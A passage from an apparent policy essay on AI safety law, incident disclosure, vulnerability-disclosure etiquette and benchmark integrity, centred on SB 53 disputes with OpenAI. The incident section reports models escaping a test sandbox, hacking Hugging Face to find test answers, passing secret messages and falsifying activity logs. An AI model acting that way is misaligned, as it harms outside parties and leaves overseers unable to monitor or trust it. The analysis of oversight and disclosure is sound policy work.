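The weakness is that a developer writes the standard the state holds it to. A company that promises five difficult tests can break the law by running only four, even if a competitor complies by running the two easy tests it promised. The more cautious company takes the greater legal risk, so its lawyers have a good reason to suggest vaguer promises. Competition for recruits might encourage more specific ones, but only if recruits read the frameworks closely enough to notice.

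OpenAI now has separate documents for its legal duties and its own safety policy. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of California's law and the European code. Its older Preparedness Framework remains in use and includes practices that go beyond the law. Separating the two makes the legal commitments easier to find, but it could also let a company make ambitious promises in one document and argue that only the other is binding.

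OpenAI's new framework divides risks into four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines three tiers of danger for most of them. In the highest tier for loss of control, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can hide what it is doing so well that monitoring can't reliably detect it. But OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", and says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", a phrase a company could use to defend many omissions.

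Audits only partly solve the problem. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the Illinois auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor could catch a company that skipped a promised test, but might have no grounds to fault one that never promised the test. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, but they leave open how detailed frameworks should be. If the state required companies to define in each framework what result would count as a failure, they would find it much harder to make vague promises.

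### The complaints against OpenAI

In early February 2026, about a month after developers' legal duty to follow their own safety frameworks took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the framework required extra safeguards for such models in case they deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid their abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken this duty by releasing the model without those safeguards.

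OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin of Encode didn't find the wording ambiguous. OpenAI also said it had no definitive test for this kind of independence and relied on proxy measures. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

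The timing of the clarification is a problem even if OpenAI's reading was right. A company is supposed to state in its framework, in advance, what it will do when a model turns out to be dangerous. If it explains an unclear condition only when it releases a model the condition might cover, readers can't tell whether it is following the rule or adjusting it.

A court would also find the dispute awkward. Judges often read an unclear contract against whoever drafted it, but tend to read an unclear penal law in favor of the defendant. Here the company wrote the unclear words and might also have to pay the penalty, so the two approaches would favor opposite sides. SB 53's good-faith exception wouldn't settle the dispute, because it covers misleading statements, not failures to follow the framework.

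The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty appears to have followed. Developers therefore still do not know how strictly the state will interpret their frameworks, which is probably what they most need to know.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra assigned no risk tiers, although the company had said in May that it would assess new models by risk tier. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit specific regulations.

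Readers probably lost little information from the missing cyberattack tier. OpenAI had rated Astra "critical" under the Preparedness Framework, whose definition of that rating closely matches the top cyberattack tier in the legal framework, and that admission is about as candid as a safety report gets. The missing tier for loss of control left a bigger gap. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so readers couldn't work out the tier from another part of the card. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment only two months earlier.

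If OpenAI assessed these models for loss of control under its legal framework, SB 53 required the report to summarize the results. If it didn't, it is unclear whether words like "exploratory" and "practicable" excuse the lack of an assessment. The state could find out whether an assessment exists by asking OpenAI for it.

### Before and after January 2026

The longest data series on openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities publish. It scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them.

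| Edition | Companies scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 |

The first two editions used the same indicators, but the researchers gathered the information themselves in 2023 and asked companies to supply it in 2024. Companies responded by disclosing many things for the first time, so some of the 21-point rise came from asking them directly. The researchers then revised the indicators for the 2025 edition and scored a different group of companies, so the 17-point fall isn't a reliable measure of growing secrecy.

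The differences between companies in the 2025 edition are more informative. IBM scored 95, while Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. IBM sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying, and it isn't competing to build the most capable model. The companies with the most dangerous models were not the most open, which is what one would expect if disclosure depends on what customers ask for.

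None of this measures the effect of SB 53, because the last of these editions came out a few weeks before the law took effect. The scores can serve as a baseline, but an imperfect one, because many indicators concern subjects the law doesn't cover, such as training data and energy use. So a developer could become much more candid about danger and barely change its score.

The timeliness of reports is easier to compare. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and in 2026 it published one for each of the four models that the Midas Project complained about. The dispute is now about the content of reports rather than whether they exist. One would hope for this change from a legal duty, but OpenAI also published system cards for most of its major models before the law, and one company's record over nine months is limited evidence.

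SB 53 has at least weakened OpenAI's excuse for not publishing a safety report on GPT-4.1, which was that it wasn't a frontier model. The law defines frontier models by computing power, so a company can no longer avoid a report simply by deciding that a model isn't one. But developers now rarely publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders often can't check whether a model is above the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definition, and must consider whether outsiders could verify it.

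OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex contains plenty of practical advice, such as limiting the model's internet access to trusted websites because access can expose passwords. Developers have commercial reasons to publish advice like this whatever the law says. OpenAI's admission that it had no definitive test for long-term independence is better evidence of candor, because it weakened the company's own case. Critics promptly used the admission against OpenAI, and other developers will have noticed.

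### The incidents of summer 2026

Safety reports describe what a developer expects from a model, while the incidents that became public between July and September 2026 show what developers disclosed after something had gone wrong.

On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an unusually automated attacker had broken into its systems. According to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, the company had gone to the police before it knew who was responsible. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its own models had broken in during a test of their hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, in order to measure what the models could do. The models found an unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that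 it might have the test answers.

| Incident | How the public found out | Did SB 53 require a report to the state? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face reported the attack, then OpenAI identified its models as the cause | No, according to a state official |
| An unreleased OpenAI model escapes its test environment and posts on GitHub, a site for sharing code | OpenAI disclosed it in July | Apparently not |
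| Anthropic and Meta models enter outside systems | The companies disclosed the incidents | No |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website in May | Reuters reported it in September | No |

Two of the answers in the last column come from Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. It also reports that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

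A late amendment narrowed the bill by limiting some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. The law's whistleblower chapter still uses a wider definition, which counts the theft of model weights if it causes property damage.

Another kind of critical safety incident makes the official answer less certain. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes only tests designed to bring out this deceptive behavior. KQED reads that exclusion as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. On August 26, more than two weeks after Snow's testimony, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts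 of their activity logs. That looks a lot like deceiving the developer to avoid its monitoring. Whether it showed a greater risk of catastrophe is debatable, but the state should at least have reconsidered the question once the logs became public knowledge.

The investigation by METR and Redwood is the most detailed public account of the attack. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Jackson and Ford (2026) note in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that an internal OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board as early as late May. All of this became public because OpenAI chose to let investigators in, not through SB 53.

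OpenAI also chose what the investigators could examine. Their evidence covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the early warnings in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. They disclosed these limits in their report, so readers can see what is missing. But OpenAI had the most to lose on the subjects that were excluded. A regulator with legal powers wouldn't have had to accept those terms.

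Journalists reported some of what the companies left out. In September, Reuters uncovered the German incident, and *The New York Times* revealed the warnings that OpenAI executives had dismissed. By then, OpenAI had been both praised and criticized for its July disclosures, which were candid but selective.

Informal pressure did more than the law that summer. Companies disclosed incidents they had no legal duty to report, and after OpenAI's first disclosures Anthropic and Meta published their own. Some of this may have been prudence rather than a norm, because Hugging Face had shown that a victim can go public first, and a developer that expects to be found out has a reason to disclose early. That incentive is weaker when there is no outside victim or the victim never notices.

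Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required annual outside audits. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the attack, which could uncover facts that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report.

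In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models for break-ins and similar incidents during training and testing. An industry executive warned that this could burden smaller competitors, an argument OpenAI had once made about state regulation in general. Monitoring would help, because a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed, but the results wouldn't become public unless the reporting rules changed too.

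Data breach laws suggest a simpler trigger for reporting. California requires companies to tell people when hackers have taken their personal data, even if nobody has been harmed. A similar rule for AI could require a public notice whenever a model enters an outside system without permission. Developers would have less room to argue about whether an incident was serious enough to report, although the state would need to allow a delay while the system's owner fixed the flaw.

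### Evidence that would show more candor

Researchers could measure candor by counting the findings in each report that reflect badly on the developer and that the law doesn't specifically require it to disclose, such as a failed safeguard or an outside tester's objection. Counting pages or statutory headings would mostly measure form. As far as possible, researchers would have to score the reports without knowing which company wrote them or when.

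Researchers would also need a comparison, since reporting could change for reasons unrelated to the law. Suppose, using invented numbers, that large developers averaged four bad findings per report before 2026 and seven afterwards, while developers outside the law went from two to four. The large developers' increase is greater by one finding per report, which is the best estimate of the law's effect. In practice the comparison would be rough, because the developers outside the law have weaker models with fewer dangers to report, and some of them are in China. More bad findings might also mean that models had become worse, so it would help to compare reports on models with similar test results.

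Incidents allow a more direct check on what developers leave out. If outsiders independently discover ten incidents in a year and the developer had already disclosed six of them, its disclosure rate is about 60%. If it disclosed 24 incidents altogether, the real total would be about 24/0.6, or 40. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. The method assumes that outsiders find a representative sample of incidents. They probably find more of those that have a victim, which developers also have the most reason to admit, so the true disclosure rate could be lower. In 2026 Hugging Face and Reuters each revealed an attack before OpenAI did, but two cases are too few to calculate a rate.

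Private documents would be even better evidence. Auditors in Illinois, or evaluators with an employee's access, could compare published safety reports with internal test results and count how often the reports left out a serious finding. Such omissions should become less common over time if the law increases candor. If it only standardizes form, the reports will become more alike but differ from the internal results as much as before, or more.

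Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of critical safety incidents. The summary will combine companies' reports anonymously, so readers won't be able to tell which developers were candid. If it lists no incidents, readers also won't know whether developers saw no problems or only problems that the definition excluded. The office could make the summary much more useful by also publishing how many reports it judged to fall below the threshold, including those from members of the public.

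## How the etiquette of reporting flaws fits with the law

Developers write their own safety reports, but outsiders find many of the flaws. Security researchers worked out what outsiders should do when they find a flaw long before frontier AI became a concern, and most now follow some version of coordinated disclosure. Unlike staged release, coordinated disclosure is clearly a norm, because people in the field publicly criticize those who break it.

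### From private report to publication

The finder first reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company or volunteer group that maintains the software. The vendor acknowledges the report and checks whether the flaw is real. The two sides then agree on a period of secrecy, commonly 90 days, while the vendor prepares a fix. Once users have had time to install the fix, the finder publishes the details and the vendor credits the finder, which helps researchers build their careers. If several organizations need to prepare, they accept an embargo, a shared date before which nobody publishes.

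Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the usual practice as making a flaw public 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a fix if the vendor finishes early.

The deadline gives the finder some power over a slow vendor. If the vendor does nothing, the finder publishes the flaw, and customers learn that the vendor had three months' warning. Attackers learn about the flaw too, so much of the harm falls on the vendor's customers. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, became known for enforcing deadlines. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait.

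There is reasonable evidence that threatening to publish a flaw gets vendors to fix it sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) found that publishing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Google's Project Zero reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. But Google can afford a lawsuit, whereas a student who threatens to publish has much less power over a vendor that threatens to sue.

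### Where the law helps and where it gets in the way

In August 2008, three MIT students planned to give a talk on flaws in Boston's subway tickets. The transit authority sued them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a federal judge blocked the talk. Another judge lifted the order ten days later. By then, the authority had made the students' confidential report public by filing it in open court.

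The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorization, and it allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. A researcher who probes somebody else's server may break it even with good intentions. The risk fell when the Supreme Court read part of the Act narrowly in 2021 and the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research, but companies can still sue.

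American copyright law forbids breaking the digital locks on software, but the Librarian of Congress has exempted good-faith security research under rules that must be renewed every three years. In 2024 the Librarian declined to add an exemption for research on bias and similar problems in AI. The Copyright Office reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid getting around a model's safeguards, which is what red-teamers try to do, and a company can close a researcher's account without going to court.

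European law fits the norm better. Since September 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Manufacturers must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. From December 2027 they must also have a coordinated disclosure policy. The norm still covers the reporting of flaws that attackers are not yet using. Dozens of security experts objected in 2023 that governments would collect a list of unfixed flaws, which spies could exploit or hackers could steal.

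China goes much further. Since September 2021, it has required companies that make network products to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The rules also restrict publication before a fix exists and forbid giving unpublished details to foreign organizations other than the vendor. In November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program used worldwide, and privately told the foundation that maintains it. This was good etiquette, but the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government.

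| Formal rule | Effect on coordinated disclosure | Type of norm |
|---|---|---|
| No general US deadline for fixing flaws | The finder's deadline does the job instead | Substitutive |
| US computer-misuse and copyright law | Mostly tolerates good-faith research but leaves a risk of lawsuits | Once close to competing, now closer to complementary |
| Companies' terms of service | Threaten people who test models without permission | Competing, if companies seldom enforce them |
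| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Supports it | Complementary, if authorities enforce the Act |
| China's reporting rules | Support secrecy before a fix but weaken the finder's threat to publish | Complementary on secrecy, no good fit on deadlines |

The terms of service are not laws, so putting them in the table stretches Helmke and Levitsky's categories. The Chinese case also fits poorly, because an effective ban on publishing can stop a finder from enforcing a deadline, which would leave no norm on deadlines to classify.

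### Flaws that nobody can quite fix

In July 2023 a group of researchers, several of them at Google DeepMind, found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce text from its training data, including people's contact details. They followed the etiquette by telling OpenAI at the end of August and waiting 90 days to publish. They pointed out that blocking one technique would not fix the underlying problem, which was that the model had memorized the text.

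A vendor can usually write, test and release a fix for an ordinary software flaw. When the flaw is in an AI model, the developer can train the model to refuse certain requests or add a filter to block them, but these measures mostly make the flaw harder to exploit, and they can also block harmless requests. Without a complete fix to wait for, it is unclear when the period of secrecy should end.

Models can also share a flaw. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) developed attacks on small open models and found that many of the attacks also worked on chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They warned the companies before publishing. Someone with fewer contacts might tell only one developer, whose fix could then alert attackers to the same flaw in other models. When anyone can download a model's weights, thousands of people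 may be running copies, with nobody able to update them all.

Finding the right recipient for a report can be hard. A company's security and content teams may each regard a jailbreak as the other's problem. When OpenAI began paying outsiders to report security flaws in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks. California accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but few flaws would meet the state's definition of such an incident before somebody got hurt.

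### Safe harbors

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and co-authors, proposed two voluntary commitments for developers. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith research in the public interest from lawsuits if the researchers followed established disclosure practices. A technical safe harbor would protect them from losing their accounts. The most important condition is that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith, because it is badly placed to judge the motives of someone whose report has just embarrassed it. Meta and Anthropic were the sole judges under their policies at the time.

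*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), written by many of the same people, proposed a shared reporting system. Researchers would use a standard form, developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, and a coordination center would pass each report to everyone it affected. This would address shared flaws better than a safe harbor at one company could. But the center would need strict rules about access because it would hold a very useful collection of unfixed weaknesses.

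Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. Anthropic began paying outsiders for certain jailbreaks in 2024, and OpenAI did something similar for biological risks in 2025. Both companies chose who took part, and OpenAI required confidentiality agreements, so neither program did much for researchers the company hadn't approved. Also in 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about vulnerabilities with one another, which is roughly what the proposed coordination center would do, but without independent researchers.

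Developers can fairly object to open-ended protection for researchers, because someone who wants a model's help with a weapon can claim to be a red-teamer, and a company cannot easily tell the difference from a few conversations. Having researchers register through a university or another outside body would reduce this problem, but it would somewhat disadvantage independent researchers without an institution.

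### More flaws than people can fix

AI puts a different strain on the etiquette by finding flaws in ordinary software faster than people can deal with them. Anthropic reported that by late May 2026 the companies in Project Glasswing, which had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, Epoch AI, 2026) counts about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organizations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

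Progress is much slower where the finder doesn't own the code. Anthropic has also scanned open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the company's figures for November 2.

| Open-source findings on November 2, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models reported | 37,966 |
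| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Marked as disclosed in the public ledger | 5,087 |
| Marked as fixed in the public ledger | 217 |

The last figure, 4%, is probably too low. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a later tally from Anthropic of 629 confirmed fixes among the 5,087 disclosed flaws, or about 12%. The records had already disagreed in September, when *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on Anthropic's own dashboard. Even earlier, the security writer Bruce Schneier had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing was fixed and that Anthropic withheld the details. The etiquette requires withholding details until a flaw is fixed, but this makes a company's claims about its own product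 very hard to check.

Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. The company's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the low number of fixes "a staggering failure". It also reports that duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. While findings wait in a queue, other people find the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service and confirmed six, all of low severity.

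Anthropic finds possible flaws faster than people can deal with them. In October, its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. Some maintainers had asked it in the spring to send reports more slowly. A deadline is a sensible way to punish a vendor that could fix a flaw but won't bother, but it does much less good when the maintainer is a volunteer who already has more reports than they have time to handle.

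### The PHP embargo

Coordinated disclosure nearly succeeded in October 2026 for PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), in 2024 a developer noticed the first signs of one of two critical flaws. Nobody then knew of a practical attack, and the security team, which worked by consensus, couldn't agree on a fix. The foundation called the delay "a structural failure".

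On August 11, 2026, the security company Calif reported a serious attack based on the same problem. OpenAI independently reported the cause on the same day, and the company Wiz followed on August 24. The foundation's paid security staff made the fix their top priority and planned to release it on October 22, under an embargo.

In *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, Daubois (2026) describes several leaks on October 20, including an anonymous post, screenshots, and a public confirmation by the security company watchTowr. The PHP team released the fix a day early. Meanwhile, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, as Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

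Gooding (2026) reports in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* that the PHP Foundation publicly accused another company, Chainguard, of breaking the embargo. Chainguard had shipped fixes before the agreed date. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026) replied in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the reports didn't hold up and that Chainguard had made the wrong call. But Arghire (2026) dated the first attack attempts to October 17, three days before the leaks, in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.

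If attackers already knew about the flaw, keeping the fix secret mainly hurt defenders. Participants in an embargo usually accept that active attacks can end it early, but here nobody had clear authority to decide whether the attacks were real. A single coordinator with that authority might have prevented the dispute, though not the anonymous leak. Chainguard still faced a penalty, which is what distinguishes a norm from a habit. Its peers named it, and its chief executive felt he had to defend the company. If projects also leave Chainguard out of future embargoes, the penalty will hurt its business.

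### Shorter deadlines

Two independent reports on one day suggest that flaws no longer stay secret for long. In November, Google's Project Zero abandoned the policy it had followed since 2021, which allowed 90 days for a fix and 30 more for users to install it. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) explains that AI has made it more likely that several people, including attackers, will find the same flaw. Attackers can also use AI to work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so the extra 30 days give users a false sense of security.

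Three days later, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic cut its own disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The new limits apply to flaws Anthropic reports from January 1, 2027, according to *AI找漏洞太快* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic will bring in an outside coordinator. It will negotiate longer periods for some difficult cases, such as flaws in critical infrastructure.

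A simple calculation shows why they might do this. Suppose the chance that somebody else would find a given flaw within 90 days used to be 10%. If AI makes such discoveries ten times as frequent, and they arrive at a constant rate, the chance rises to about 65%. Cutting the window to 30 days lowers it to about 30%, which is still three times the old risk.

The shorter window helps only if maintainers can meet it. The PHP team took 71 days from the August reports to the release, with paid staff eventually working through weekends. A 30-day deadline would have run out on September 10. Publishing then would have exposed most of the web to a flaw that had no fix, so the finder would almost certainly have granted an extension. If finders often have to grant extensions, vendors will stop taking the deadline seriously. Money for maintainers, or a tested fix attached to each report, would probably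 help more than a stricter deadline.

### Telling the government first

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

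In July, Anthropic had handled a similar discovery differently. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on two algorithms, one of them in a weakened form, because the attacks did not affect any system in use.

The main argument for going to the government first is that a widely used algorithm has no vendor. Thousands of organizations have to replace it, and a government can warn the most sensitive ones privately and press the others to hurry. Naming the algorithm would also tell attackers what to target with their own models. Secrecy of this kind has worked before. In the 1970s IBM discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, designed the US encryption standard to resist it, and kept the method secret at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). Academics did not publish it until around 1990.

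But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them. For years it kept a flaw in Windows for its own use. Somebody leaked its tools in April 2017, and within weeks the WannaCry attack exploited the flaw and disrupted British hospitals. A government that is first to learn of a flaw can exploit it, and people in other countries have good reason to worry. The companies reported their findings voluntarily, whereas Chinese law requires it, but in both cases a state knows about a flaw before the people who depend on the software do.

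Secrecy also caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) reports speculation that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within weeks. Independent experts couldn't settle whether this was true because they had nothing to examine. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), discussing the July findings, explains that cryptographers usually need to examine such results closely. A full attack is easy to check by running it, but checking a subtler one often takes human experts.

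Telling the government first was probably right here, because so many systems would have to change. But the arrangement is weaker because the companies announced no publication date. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, the finder can punish delay by publishing, but a government that can postpone publication indefinitely faces no such pressure. The companies could restore some of that pressure by setting a date for independent cryptographers from several countries to review the work, even if the full methods stayed secret for longer.

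### Measuring the effect of legal protection

Researchers say that the law deters them. In a survey that a US Commerce Department agency published in 2016, 60% of the researchers who responded cited possible legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. But this measures fear rather than behavior, and a researcher who fears a lawsuit may still report a flaw anonymously or publish it without warning anyone.

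Comparing the number of reports before and after a company adopts a safe harbor would be a misleading way to judge its effect, because AI is increasing the number of reports everywhere. Many of these reports are also useless. Between July 1 and October 21, the PHP security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicate, or impossible to reproduce. It would be better to count only reports that were valid, new to the developer, and serious enough to make it change something.

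Developers could run a fairly clean experiment to test whether fear of legal action keeps researchers from reporting flaws. Suppose 400 researchers applied to test a model, and the company gave a random half of them a written promise not to sue them or close their accounts over good-faith work. Everyone would get the same access and payments. If the protected half sent 60 useful reports and the others sent 40, the promise would probably be the reason. If each half sent about 50, legal fear would not be what was deterring researchers, at least among those willing to apply. The most nervous researchers might never apply, so the experiment could understate the effect.

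Belgian law allows a broader test of how legal protection affects reporting. Since February 2023, it has protected people who look for flaws without permission, provided they act in good faith, do no more than necessary, and report quickly to the vendor and the national cybersecurity center. Researchers could roughly estimate the effect for ordinary software by comparing useful reports about Belgian organizations with those about similar organizations in neighboring countries, before and after that date. An estimate for AI models would require a developer or government to offer the same protection to people who test them.

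## Whether rules can rest on the field's own benchmarks

Researchers can usually demonstrate a software flaw, but they have no equally clear way to show how capable or dangerous a whole model is, so developers, customers and regulators all rely on benchmark scores. A score means little unless the people who produced it followed certain rules, most of them unwritten.

### What researchers expect of a score

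Researchers expect developers to report results on the same tests as their rivals and to keep the test questions out of the training data, because a model that has seen the answers may simply repeat them. In 2024 researchers at the company Scale AI checked whether models were doing this by writing more than 1,000 new problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, though the leading ones hardly dropped.

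Comparisons should also test models under the same conditions. A model that solves a problem on 30% of attempts will solve it at least once in five attempts about 83% of the time. A chart that compares one model's best of five attempts with another's first attempt is therefore misleading, even if every number on it is correct.

Breaking these rules can be very profitable. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by scores on a single leaderboard. Breaches are also hard to prove, because only the developer can search its training data, and test questions spread so widely online that they can end up there by accident. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of the problems. OpenAI, which had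 announced a record score on the benchmark the month before, had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems.

### Llama 4 in the Arena

The leaderboard Willison describes is Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now just Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type a question, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength. If two models have strengths a and b, the first wins with probability

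a/(a + b)

On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. Visitors ask new questions every day, so the Arena looked harder to cheat than a fixed test.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. An experimental version had come second in the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The experimental version gave long, expressive answers full of emoji, and users soon noticed that the version they could download didn't. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The two rankings measure different things, but the gap between them is large.

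The Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customized versions, and Meta had labeled this one experimental, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. The operators still published more than 2,000 of the contests, said in a statement that Willison reproduces that Meta's "interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect", and then tightened the policy. People had punished Meta for something no written rule clearly covered, which is good evidence of a norm.

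### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. They examined data on about 2 million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that had complained that the Arena showed its model to too few visitors. They disclose this, which is relevant when judging their conclusions.

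Their main finding was that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best score. Between January and March 2025 they identified 27 private versions from Meta, all shortly before the Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta's total was 43 when they included the Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

Private testing also gives developers data, because a developer that runs its own model for the Arena sees every question visitors ask it. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%. Seeing old questions helps developers prepare for new ones, since 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

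To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. They tested the copies against a small Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena questions for which another AI model judges the answers. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
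|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

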